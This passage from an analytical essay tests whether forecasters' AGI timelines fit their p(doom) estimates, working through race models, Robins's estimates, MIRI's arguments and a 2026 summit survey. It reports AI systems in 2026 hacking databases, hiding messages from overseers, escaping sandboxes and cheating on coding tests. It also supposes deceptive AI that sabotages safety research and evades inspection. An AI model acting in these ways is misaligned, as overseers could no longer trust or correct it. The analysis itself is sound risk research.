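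Forethought's appendix also estimates the chance of other catastrophes, mainly wars and biological weapons, again assuming that neither an AI nor a tiny group of people takes over. One set of guesses is 3% if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027 and 5% if by 2045, and the other is 1.5% and 4.5%. These catastrophes include pandemics that somebody designs with AI's help, which are harder to classify. If such a pandemic came before AGI and caused an existential catastrophe, a forecaster who counts misuse of AI should include it in q, the risk from weaker AI.

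Forethought multiplies these guesses by several others to get a score for each date. In one set, the scores are 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. Each score is an estimate of the chance of a nearly ideal future if AI does not take over, so subtracting it from 1 does not give a p(doom).

### Four shapes for the risk curve

The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate the shapes.

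| Shape | Risk if AGI arrives in 2030, 2040 or 2060 | Beliefs that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 50%, 35%, 15% | Research, laws and warnings accumulate, and AGI is late because every step is hard, so takeoff is slow. Forethought holds a view like this about AI takeover. |
| Stays flat | 30%, 30%, 30% | Alignment is either easy or impossible whatever the date, or useful research can't begin until AGI is close. |
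| Rises | 20%, 35%, 50% | Chips pile up while researchers look for a missing idea, more developers can build AGI, or a kind of AI that is harder to align replaces today's. Altman's 2023 argument relied on the first of these. |
| Falls, then rises | 45%, 20%, 40% | Several more years allow better safety work, but after that less careful developers take the lead. Amodei describes a similar pattern for a deliberate slowdown. |

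## Judging very short timelines with very low risk

Ruth expects AGI within three years and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. These estimates are compatible, but only if she is very optimistic that AGI will go well. If she gives a 90% chance to AGI arriving by 2035, her probability of catastrophe given AGI by then is at most about 1.1% (1%/90%). It is lower if any of her 1% comes from AGI that arrives later.

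In the race model, AGI comes before a solution with probability a/(a + c), where a is the average wait for a solution and c is the average wait for AGI. If c is three years and the probability is 1%, then a is 3/99 of a year, or about eleven days. Ruth presumably doesn't expect a solution that soon, so she must think that researchers have nearly solved the problem already, that people would survive a failure to solve it, or that a race is the wrong model.

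Survival alone has to do a great deal of work before the wait becomes believable:

| Chance of surviving unsolved alignment | Average wait for a solution that gives a 1% risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11 days |
| 40% | 19 days |
| 90% | 4 months |
| 95% | 9 months |
| 98% | 3 years |
| 99% | any length |

The table assumes that a solution exists. If Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that none exists, she needs a survival chance above 90% however fast the research goes.

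She can also reach 1% by combining several moderate beliefs. In this invented example, each percentage is conditional on the beliefs above it being false.

| Belief | Chance that it holds | Risk left if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Current training already gives AI acceptable aims | 80% | 20% |
| Errors appear early and developers correct them | 60% | 8% |
| AI finishes the alignment research in time | 40% | 4.8% |
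| AGI lacks the power to take over | 50% | 2.4% |
| Institutions and slow adoption limit the damage | 60% | 0.96% |

### Evidence for and against the five beliefs

The case for current training is that models learn from human writing what people mean by good behaviour, and developers can then train them to follow written principles. Today's assistants usually interpret requests sensibly, something many researchers once expected to be hard. But trial-and-error training on long tasks may reward a model for grabbing resources or getting around restrictions. Ruth's belief would gain support if next year's models broke fewer rules than this year's on tests that developers hadn't trained them for. It would lose support if longer training on independent work led to more rule-breaking, or if models misbehaved mainly when nothing suggested they were being monitored.

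Early errors help only if developers can fix the cause. If a new generation of models appears every six months, Ruth's three years allow about six rounds of correction. The best evidence for her low risk estimate would be fixes that still work several generations later. She should worry if developers discover old problems by accident, or if they release models with known problems because a competitor is about to release one.

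Ruth may expect AI to do the remaining research. Suppose it can take over alignment research one year before AGI arrives. If she relied on this alone, a 1% chance of failure would require the average wait for a solution to drop to about eleven weeks. On a problem that would take people thirty years, AI would have to work about 140 times as fast as they do. The 40% in the table needs a speed-up of only about 15 times. The experiments on automated research described earlier support her expectation for failures that researchers can already measure, but the UK institute's argument about unnoticed mistakes counts against it for other failures.

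An AGI might also be too weak to take over. It could match an office worker at every task and still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. However, it could run as many copies, earn money, and persuade or pay people to act for it. It could also help build a stronger system, so its weakness may keep the risk low for only a year or two, while Ruth's 1% covers the century. Tests of whether AI agents can escape supervision, raise money and keep themselves running would help show how long the risk would stay low.

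Finally, Ruth may trust institutions. The essay *My AI vibes are shifting* argues that competition between many companies leaves room for governments to stop any one of them deploying a catastrophic system. It points out that Tesla has no army and that no company has replaced the East India Company. Companies usually obey governments, but their AI systems may not. More competitors also means more chances for one of them to lose control of its AI.

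Slow adoption is a separate reason for hope. *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. It says the gap could be very short. A long gap would protect people from an AI that needs access to hospitals, banks and armies to cause a catastrophe, but not from one that can cause it from inside the company that built it.

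### The 2.76% essay

Forecasters rarely publish enough of their reasoning for anyone to check which of these beliefs they hold. Liam Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, published nearly all of his in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). He gave AGI an 85% chance of arriving by 2040. His timeline is longer than Ruth's, but his combination of timeline and risk is similar, since dividing 2.76 by 85 gives a conditional risk of only 3.2%.

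He used a list of eleven claims by Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts the chance of doom at roughly 50%. Shapira thinks anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of the claims.

| Claim | Robins's probability, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon (by 2040) | 15% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
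| 4. Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% |
| 5. Development is safe (people would spot and stop a misaligned AGI) | 20% |
| 6. Capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | combined with claim 5 |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| 8. Aligning superintelligence is tractable | 20% |
| 9. Peace will follow once superintelligence is aligned | 80% |
| 10. An unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% |
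| 11. Believing in AI doom is bad reasoning | true, but mostly irrelevant |

The 50% for claim 7 consists of a 2% chance that AI has no goals of its own, 40% that it is aligned by default, and 8% that it is misaligned but has no wish to expand.

Robins combined the numbers in a flowchart and got 30.63%. The steps below give a result within 0.01 percentage points of his, and they also reproduce the 42.22% he got in 2026 from new numbers.

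- Superintelligence arrives by 2040: 85% × 99% = 84.2%
- It arrives and is hostile (claims 3, 4, 7 and 8 are all false): 84.2% × 99% × 70% × 50% × 80% = 23.3%
- It is hostile, nobody stops it and it doesn't spare us: 23.3% × 80% × 99% = 18.5%
- It isn't hostile, but peace doesn't follow: (84.2% − 23.3%) × 20% = 12.2%
- Total: 30.6%

About two fifths of the total therefore comes from superintelligence that isn't hostile. For claim 9, Robins gave an 80% chance that an aligned superintelligence leads to utopia, and the calculation counts the other 20% as doom. But a future can fall well short of utopia without being a catastrophe. Some of those 12 points probably don't belong in a p(doom), and they certainly don't belong in one that he went on to describe as the chance that you and everyone you love will be dead.

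Multiplying the percentages also requires each one to take account of the earlier ones. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a July 2025 debate with Robins, Shapira warned that Robins's claims weren't independent events that could be rigorously multiplied. Claims 4, 7 and 8 are all partly about whether AI ends up with good aims. Multiplying their chances of being false gives a 28% chance that all three are false. With the same individual percentages, that chance could be as high as 50% if the claims tend to be true together, or zero if exactly one of them is always true. The total would then be between 17% and 41%. I expect the dependence to raise the total, because a discovery that training gives people little control over an AI's aims would count against all three claims. Robins explained in the debate that claim 8 concerns AI that isn't aligned by default, which justifies that part of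 the multiplication, but the other claims need similar conditions.

The year 2040 affects only claim 1, so the baseline risk given AGI is 36% (30.6/85) whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2039. Robins wrote that a long gap between AGI and superintelligence would postpone doom without really changing its probability. That implies a flat risk curve, which could be right, but he doesn't argue for it in his essay. The next question to ask him is whether he would still give 20% to claims 5 and 8 if AGI were one year away or fourteen years away.

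The low number comes from three adjustments, which Robins called Bayes factors. He multiplied by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem to be. Together they cut 30.63% to 2.76%. As a commenter on the essay noticed, the answer could not have been above 9%, which is what someone who began certain of doom would have got.

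A Bayes factor is how many times more likely some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It multiplies the odds of the claim, not its probability. Multiplying odds of 30.63 to 69.37 by 0.09 gives odds equivalent to a probability of 3.8%. Using odds instead of probability makes only a small difference here, but it would matter far more for somebody who started at 90%.

Robins took the superforecasters' factor from a study in which a group of AI sceptics had an average p(doom) of 0.12% by 2100. The study had sought out sceptics, so they weren't typical superforecasters. It also counted only extinction or an extremely long collapse, so a takeover that left most people alive wouldn't have qualified. A less obvious problem, and a more important one for this comparison, is that superforecasters may give a low p(doom) because they expect AGI to come late or not at all. Suppose one of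 them gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving and puts p(doom) at 1%, which makes her conditional risk 5%. Someone who trusts her about the danger but gives AGI an 85% chance should have a p(doom) of about 4%, because her 1% depends on a timeline he rejects.

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), Robins calls his earlier use of Bayes factors "completely wrong" and replaces it with a weighted average, giving 40% weight to his own estimate and 60% to the superforecasters' median. That median is a 0.88% chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The new method still combines estimates that assume different timelines, since the superforecasters' figures discussed earlier imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, and Robins now gives 95% by 2040.

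His original pair of estimates was coherent, but he based it on trust in other people's judgement. From his own view of the technology, he thought that AGI would probably arrive by 2040 and that aligning superintelligence was unlikely to succeed. When a forecaster combines short timelines with low risk, it is worth asking for her estimates both from her own reasoning and after deferring to others.

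### What AI systems did in 2026

Ruth's first two beliefs are about how current systems behave, and there has been a lot of evidence about that this year. Robins mentions AI systems that hacked into other organisations' databases and sent each other messages written to avoid their overseers' notice, although the systems admitted that such actions were wrong. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged they can't stop their models from breaking out of sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them.

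Developers publish similar evidence from their own tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. On the impossible coding tasks mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. Such tests can be designed to tempt a model, so we can't infer from their rates how often it cheats in ordinary work. Tests can also miss failures that nobody has thought to test for, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

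This evidence makes it hard to argue that current training reliably gives AI acceptable aims. Some capable models will break rules they understand when that helps them finish a task. This doesn't mean that they want power for its own sake or would resist correction. An agent that hacks a database to complete its assignment is still, in a warped way, doing what somebody asked, but the same behavior would be worrying in a much more capable agent.

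The same incidents support Ruth's second belief, because people noticed them and survived. Robins counted them as evidence both ways, lowering the chance that intelligence brings goodness from 30% to 15% and raising the chance that people would stop a misaligned AGI from 20% to 30%. He also thought the past year had disproved the fear that AI would jump from harmless to deadly without warning, which seems too strong to me. There have been warnings so far, but we don't know that the later, more dangerous steps will be as gradual, especially if AI does more of the work of building its successors.

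He was also encouraged by the response. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior managers, signed a statement asking the American government to help slow progress across the industry. This shows that people inside the companies are paying attention, but the statement doesn't itself impose any limits.

Ruth can use a Bayes factor to work out how much the incidents should raise her probability of catastrophe. Suppose she would have given them a 30% chance of happening if AI is heading for a good outcome, and 90% if it is heading for catastrophe. Her odds of catastrophe should then triple from 1:99 to 3:99, which raises her probability from 1% to about 3%. If she stays at 1%, she should be able to explain that she expected incidents like these whichever way AI was heading, or name some good news that offset them.

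### Dean Ball's forecast

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump White House's AI Action Plan, expects very capable AI soon and is fairly relaxed about the danger. In a November debate, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (Shapira, 2025), he imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, was speeding up AI research, and was better than anyone at programming and legal reasoning. He guessed that it would exist by "roughly 2030" without posing the risks that worried Tegmark, a physicist who wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Ball didn't rule those risks out, but said, "I just place a lower probability on them."

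That remark compares him with Tegmark without giving a number, so we can't divide it by anything. The system he described may also fall short of AGI, since he didn't say it could do nearly all the work people do. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said some form of superintelligence was very likely in under twenty years, and called AI-assisted bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously".

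His reasons are easier to examine. He suspected that companies wouldn't release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government, and he hadn't seen a persuasive account of how AI would physically cause extinction. He also pointed out that companies are already liable for harm they cause recklessly, but conceded that liability wouldn't help if everyone were dead.

The first reason depends on companies recognising a dangerous model, and on the danger beginning only when they release it. But an AI that escapes from a sandbox can do damage before the company decides whether to release it. His second reason is a fair challenge that people who predict extinction should try to answer. But someone can expect to lose to a stronger chess player without knowing how, so the lack of a detailed story is weaker evidence against extinction when the AI is much more capable than its opponents. The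 second reason also doesn't cover a permanent loss of control in which people survive.

### Many chances to get it right

I think the most persuasive case for Ruth is that developers can align AI one generation at a time, instead of having to align a superintelligence in three years. Each generation is only somewhat more capable than the last, so developers can use a model they trust to watch and test the next one, and learn from each failure. Training a leading model is expensive, and its rivals are usually close behind, so no single model is likely to gain enough of an advantage to defeat everyone else. If this is right, the race model is misleading because there is no single point by which alignment must be complete, just as engineers didn't need a complete theory of flight safety before they built the first airliner.

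Even then, if there are twenty generations between today's models and superintelligence, and each has the same chance of causing a failure that people can't reverse, that chance must be only about 0.05% to keep the total risk at 1%.

The reply is that a misaligned model can do lasting harm long before it could overpower humanity. Developers increasingly use AI to build the next AI. A model with bad aims could quietly do poor safety research, overlook faults in its successor, or train the successor to share its aims. Developers would then be relying on the misaligned model to check for problems it had caused, and each new generation could inherit them.

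This undermines the earlier table, where five moderate beliefs left a risk of about 1%. A deceptive AI could pass its training tests, hide its errors, spoil the research, gain power gradually and reassure regulators. Suppose Ruth gives a 10% chance to a future with such an AI, and thinks each of the five safeguards would work only 10% of the time in it. All five would then fail in 59% of those futures (0.9⁵). These failures would add 5.9 percentage points to her p(doom), nearly six times her stated total, even if every other future were safe. To stay at 1%, she can give such a future at most about a 1.7% chance.

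She may have good grounds for such confidence. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden aim and then see whether other people or AI systems find it. If the aim were nearly always found, even in models more capable than the ones doing the checking, she could reasonably put the probability of deceptive futures near 1.7%. The reply shows that she can't get to 1% by multiplying the safeguards' chances of failure unless she has considered what could defeat all of them at once, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

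### Combinations that do conflict

Some beliefs that people hold alongside short timelines rule out a 1% risk. Suppose Ruth puts the risk at 1%, but also expects AGI in three years on average, thinks alignment will take an average of thirty, and thinks that failing to solve it first is usually fatal. The race formula gives a 91% chance that AGI comes before alignment is solved. If more than half of those cases are fatal, the risk is above 45%. Ruth has to give up one of her four claims or reject the formula. If she rejects it, she should explain why the two waiting times would depend on each other so strongly.

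Ruth also can't rely on AI to finish the research after AGI arrives if she expects takeoff to last a month and thinks no company will pause. If she says that AGI will be too weak to be dangerous but will have designed a superintelligence within a year, she needs a separate reason to think the superintelligence is safe.

The two forecasts can also conflict by making different assumptions about government. A forecaster may say AGI will arrive in three years because nobody will slow the companies down, and that the risk is low because governments will make them stop and test anything dangerous. Serious testing could take months or years, so she should recalculate her timeline with the testing included, or her risk without it.

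Slow adoption conflicts with some short timelines too. If by "AGI in three years" Ruth means that AI will be doing most jobs by then, she can't also expect businesses to take decades to adopt it.

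## Judging long timelines with near-certain doom

Martin's 95% leaves only 5% for all futures without an AI catastrophe, including those where nobody builds AGI. Suppose he gives 20% to AGI before 2050 and 80% to AGI between 2050 and 2100. Even if AGI before 2050 were certain to cause catastrophe, the other 75 percentage points would have to come from AGI after 2050, which would then have about a 94% chance of causing one (75/80). If he instead gives 5% to no AGI by 2100, that accounts for the whole 5%, so AGI must be certain to cause catastrophe if it arrives by then.

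The race model gives a similarly extreme answer. If the average wait for AGI is forty years, and failing to solve alignment first is always fatal, a 95% chance of catastrophe requires an average wait of 760 years for a solution. If people have even a 2% chance of surviving without a solution, the required wait rises to about 1,270 years, and if that chance is above 5%, no wait is long enough to make catastrophe 95% likely.

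Martin can bring the wait down by doubting that a solution exists:

| Chance that no solution exists | Average wait for a solution, if one exists, that gives a 95% risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 760 years |
| 50% | 360 years |
| 80% | 120 years |
| 90% | 40 years |
| 93% | 16 years |

The difficulty of predicting the 2070s isn't enough to rule out Martin's 94%. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers a similar objection by comparing humanity to someone with a lottery ticket, who doesn't have a 50% chance of winning just because they don't know which number will come up. The comparison is fair if good outcomes are rare, but Martin also has to believe that they will still be rare after forty more years of looking for them. He can't use Kokotajlo's reason for fearing late arrival, because it depended on expecting AGI early.

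### Claims that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, whose 99.9% estimate appeared earlier, argues that nobody can keep lasting control of a superintelligence. If he is right, the date of AGI hardly affects the risk, and Martin's risk curve can be flat and very high. But Martin has to be very sure that Yampolskiy is right. If Martin would otherwise expect a solution in forty years, he has to put the chance that control is impossible at 90%, as the table shows.

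In *The Control Problem*, a forum discussion, one participant suggests that an aligned AI could first design a sturdier successor, with enough error-correcting code that its copies would almost never become corrupted. Another replies that error correction doesn't work like that across every level of a real system, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever thinks such machinery can stay safe. That may be a sensible rule for deciding whether to build the machinery, but a lack of proof that it's safe doesn't make the probability of failure 90%, just as a meltdown isn't 90% likely because engineers can't prove that a reactor will never have one.

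Martin could answer that a reactor runs for a few decades, but control over a superintelligence has to last as long as the superintelligence does, so a small chance of failure each year adds up. This is a better argument, but it implies that many of the catastrophes would happen after 2100. He would also have to rule out a superintelligence that people can't control but that treats them well.

Forty years would also give researchers time to demonstrate the impossibility and warn everyone. Martin's 95% leaves at most a 5% chance that developers hold off until 2100, so he has to explain why they would go ahead despite the warnings.

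### The attempt that nobody can rehearse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* that failure on the first really dangerous try is fatal. Researchers can experiment on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but they eventually have to apply what they learned to AI that could. *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* treats that change from safe to dangerous conditions as a second difficulty, separate from having only one try.

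*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses the Mars Observer as an example of how preparation can fail. The mission won approval in 1984 and launched in 1992, at a cost of $813 million. Controllers lost contact with the probe after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted, a fault that eight years of preparation on the ground had not revealed.

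In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that a failure could be final, but points out that people can still learn from failures that aren't. For example, they might catch a weaker AI trying to take over. The moon landing worked the first time because engineers had practised in similar but less dangerous conditions. A commenter on *Irretrievability* complains that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that there is only one critical try with the claim that people can't learn much before it. Martin needs the second claim, because the first is compatible with almost any level of risk.

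MIRI does defend the second claim. You can't find out whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching, and testing an AI that has no real chance of taking over has much the same problem. Unlike a leaky valve, a clever AI might behave better during inspections. Studying the inside of the AI could avoid this problem, but MIRI is pessimistic about that too, because it thinks the same machinery makes a superintelligence both dangerous and useful.

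These are good reasons to expect alignment to be difficult, but they don't obviously make forty years of work on it nearly worthless. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that engineers with good enough blueprints don't build the same bridge a hundred times to check that it will stand. The essay's main worry is that AGI will arrive before we have good enough blueprints for aligning it, and that worry should shrink with each decade Martin adds to his timeline.

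### Research that gets no closer

Martin may instead think that alignment research is making no real progress. MIRI has studied the technical problem for two decades and thinks the field is far from a solution. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would help. The programme's leaders would have to identify the few people who can tell a sound proposal from a deadly one, among many people with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. They would then have to be willing to reject every proposal for as long as all of them were bad.

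But this describes the field as it is now, and many of the people who will work on alignment in 2066 haven't been born yet. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, doesn't seem to think the problem is beyond human ability. In a passage quoted in a discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy update, he says that what undermines his hope is that nobody seems to be working on the hard parts. Forty years is long enough for people to start working on them.

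The lack of success so far is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose today is a random moment in the period when alignment is unsolved. A problem that has been open for T years then has a T/(T + 40) chance of staying open for another 40. After 20 years, that chance is one in three. The track record alone would support a 95% chance only after 760 years of failure.

MIRI could fairly object that this rule ignores what we know about the problem. If experiments can't show researchers which of their ideas are wrong, more time may only produce more ideas. Martin can test this by looking for alignment questions on which researchers disagreed ten years ago but now agree because of evidence. If he finds several, he should doubt that the research is failing to converge.

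### Competition that defeats every agreement

Governments could prevent the catastrophe Martin expects without solving alignment, by stopping everyone from building superintelligence. If an effective agreement would prevent it, and Martin wants to allow at most a 5% chance of such an agreement within forty years, that chance can average no more than about 0.13% a year.

Soares and Carlsmith argued about this in 2021, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares thought governments would waste any warning they got. The coronavirus had been a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he bet governments still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous), although only a handful of academics were defending it and AI has far richer defenders. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the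 public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing clusters.

Soares agreed that a disaster like that might be enough, but he didn't expect one because he thought an AI able to do so much damage could probably kill everyone. His reply is strongest if AI goes from harmless to deadly very quickly. If Martin's AGI takes forty years because every step is difficult, there should be more time for medium-sized disasters.

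Some agreements also take a long time to reach. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, and although it hasn't stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, it has probably slowed it. Martin could reply that a superintelligence treaty would fail if even one party cheated. This is a serious difficulty, but it concerns how long an agreement would last, and he also needs some reason to think the time gained would be useless.

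### A danger that returns every year

Surviving the arrival of AGI may not be enough. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland complains that people ask whether humanity avoids a catastrophe when they should ask whether it reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Without such a state, even a modest yearly danger becomes overwhelming. A risk of 3% a year adds up to 95% over a century:

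1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This is probably the easiest way to reach Martin's number without believing anything very strange about a particular year. But long timelines make it harder, because they leave fewer years for the risk to accumulate. If AGI arrives in 2066, a risk of 3% a year adds up to about 64% over the 34 years before 2100. Reaching 95% by then would take a risk of over 8% a year. Martin can keep the 3% and still reach 95% if he moves his horizon to the 2160s.

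The yearly risk may also fall as people gain experience. If it starts at 3% and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the total probability of catastrophe never goes much above 45%. Martin might expect the yearly risk to rise, because AI will get cheaper and more groups will be able to build it. He needs to explain why neither good institutions nor a well-aligned AI would ever bring the danger under control.

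### What MIRI actually predicts

MIRI is a poor example of long timelines with near-certain doom, although it is famous for pessimism and says that alignment could take generations. That is how long the research might need, and MIRI doesn't expect to have that much time. *The Problem* says that MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. This timeline is loose, but much closer to Ruth's than to Martin's.

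The near-certainty is also conditional. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". MIRI predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods. It writes that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, but then explains what happens "against a technical backdrop that's at all like the current one". It also expects that there are, in principle, ways to build AI without the defects it describes.

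Soares's estimate of the risk depends heavily on when AGI arrives. In his 2021 comments he gave catastrophe by 2070 a 77% chance, or about 90% if powerful AI became feasible by then, and he thought even these figures were a bit low. Most of his hope came from the chance that there would be more time than he expected. When Carlsmith asked about AGI that arrives after 2070, Soares said he would give much better odds. His pessimism about the decades before 2070 therefore doesn't support a 94% risk in the second half of the century.

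MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, while preserving access to today's safe applications. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the plan concerns verification. The agreement would last until development could go ahead safely. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

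Kokotajlo and Larsen propose a milder plan, a slowdown of perhaps a decade, though Axios reports that it would also force companies to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries. Anyone who thinks the problem needs several generations of researchers would consider a decade far too short.

### Forty ordinary years and a forty-year halt

A person can say that decades of ordinary progress won't help and also campaign for a halt that lasts decades without being inconsistent, provided that the two periods differ in something other than length.

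One difference is who does the research. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it can't, because researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to make AI or somebody would get around the ban. The best plan the site offers is to use the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology. The goal is to have researchers who would never predict that an engineering project would finish on time unless it really would. According to the site, today's scientists depend too much on trial and error to get superintelligence right the first time.

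As a rough illustration, suppose alignment would take ordinary researchers a hundred years on average, which is one way to read "multiple generations", and enhanced researchers would work five times as fast. For simplicity, the last row ignores the time it would take to produce the enhanced researchers.

| Situation | Average wait for a solution | Average wait for superintelligence | Chance that superintelligence comes first |
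|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress, short timeline | 100 years | 5 years | 95% |
| Ordinary progress, Martin's timeline | 100 years | 40 years | 71% |
| A halt, with ordinary researchers | 100 years | 60 years | 63% |
| A halt, with enhanced researchers | 20 years | 60 years | 25% |

The halt achieves little here until the researchers change. The table also shows that a view of the problem pessimistic enough to imply a 95% chance of catastrophe on a short timeline implies only a 71% chance on Martin's.

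The other difference is that during a halt, the law would forbid developers from using alignment discoveries to build AI. According to the same page, researchers would understand language models well enough to build more efficient AI long before they understood them well enough to align one. In ordinary decades, developers would use that partial knowledge straight away, so alignment research would keep bringing AGI closer. A halt can also last until researchers are ready for AGI, whereas ordinary progress produces it whether or not they are. These differences are real, but they also make the halt fragile, because each discovery that makes AI cheaper to build makes the ban harder to enforce.

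Martin could use this second difference to defend his 95%. He would have to believe that alignment never gains on capability in ordinary conditions, however slowly both advance. He would have more trouble appealing to smarter researchers, because biotechnology will also advance during his forty ordinary years. Children born with enhanced intelligence in the 2030s would be adults well before 2066. He can say that most of them would work on building AGI, but then he should ask whether his timeline is too long.

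### The twenty-year premise

Some people argue that having less than twenty years to prepare would by itself make doom likely. The premise comes from an illustration in Soares's comments on Carlsmith. Carlsmith had broken the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5% by 2070. Soares objected that multiplying many uncertain steps tends to give a low answer whatever the subject, since six steps at 50% each come to less than 2%.

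To show that the method works as well in the other direction, Soares listed three things humanity might need to survive until 2070: at least twenty years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that deals with alignment competently. Giving these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% yields a 22.5% chance of survival. He said explicitly that these weren't his numbers.

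Forum users later turned the list around, so that missing any one of the three conditions was enough for doom. The first condition then implies that humanity would probably die if it had nineteen years, even if alignment were pretty easy and competent people were working on it. To believe this very strong claim, you have to think that those people would still fail, that AI would by default have far-reaching aims and seize whatever power it needed, and that it wouldn't care even slightly about keeping humans alive. Someone who already expects doom may accept all of these, but then their conclusion depends mostly on those beliefs rather than on the twenty-year threshold. The premise would be much easier to believe if the threshold were two years.

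Carlsmith had made the basic objection when he first read the list: there was surely some chance of surviving with less than twenty years, and some chance that a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem. If people survive in even a fifth of the futures where a condition fails, the 22.5% becomes 38%.

The premise makes survival more likely for somebody who expects more than twenty years. The dates at the start of this section give Martin at least an 80% chance of having twenty years, and Soares's other two percentages then give a 36% chance of survival. To get down to 5%, Martin would have to lower his estimates for an easy problem and for a competent research culture to about 25% each. He might have reasons to do that, but a shortage of time can't be one of them.

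He should also check whether the conditions are independent. Ruth's safeguards could all fail together. Martin's conditions could also all hold together, because a world that takes AI seriously is likely to have both a better research culture and more time.

### Beliefs that Martin can't combine

Suppose Martin says that doom is 95% likely, that AGI is about forty years away, and that twenty years of ordinary research would probably solve alignment. If "probably" means 60%, and AGI has an 80% chance of taking longer than twenty years, then researchers finish first in at least 40% of futures, however the two are related. But Martin expects only 5% of futures to end well, so at least seven out of eight of the futures where researchers finish first must still end in catastrophe. He could explain this by saying that developers will ignore the solution, but if he doesn't believe that, he has to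 change one of his three claims.

Martin also can't explain his long timeline by predicting a ban while explaining his high risk by saying that competition defeats every agreement. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen as a common mistake, and it is easy to make here. If Martin thinks developers could build AGI by 2035 but will be stopped until 2066, he expects an agreement to hold for three decades.

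A less obvious conflict arises when a forecaster expects AGI to take forty years because today's methods won't get there, but adopts MIRI's 90% probability of doom unchanged. MIRI's case for near-certain doom is largely based on problems with today's methods, which grow an AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece. Different methods might produce an AI that is even harder to align, but the forecaster would need to say what she expects that AI to be like.

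## Comparing the pair with surveys and with the forecaster's own revisions

Most of the tests so far need the forecaster to explain her reasoning. If she can't or won't, we can still look at how other people pair a timeline with a risk, and at what happened to her own p(doom) when she revised her timeline.

### Fifty-nine answers from a summit

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, and how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Fifty-nine respondents let the organisers publish their answers.

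| | Median | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Risk before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

The correlation between the two answers was −0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, as most listeners would predict, but the tendency was weak. A straight line drawn through the answers accounts for only about 6% of the variation in risk, which is the square of the correlation. The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. Using the line to guess each person's risk from their timeline would still leave errors with a standard deviation of about 23.4 points.

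The true correlation could also be zero. If the 59 were a random sample from a larger group, a rough 95% interval for the correlation in that group would run from −0.48 to +0.01.

To apply the line to Ruth and Martin, we need the standard deviation of the AGI dates. The organisers' summary doesn't give it, but the middle half of the dates suggests about four years, which makes the line fall by roughly 1.5 percentage points of risk per year. It then predicts a risk of 42% for Ruth's date of 2029 and −13% for Martin's 2066. The impossible negative probability arises because nobody in the sample gave a date later than 2045, so we can't use the survey to learn what people with Martin's timeline think. The lowest risk that any of the 59 respondents gave was 5%, which is still higher than Ruth's 1%.

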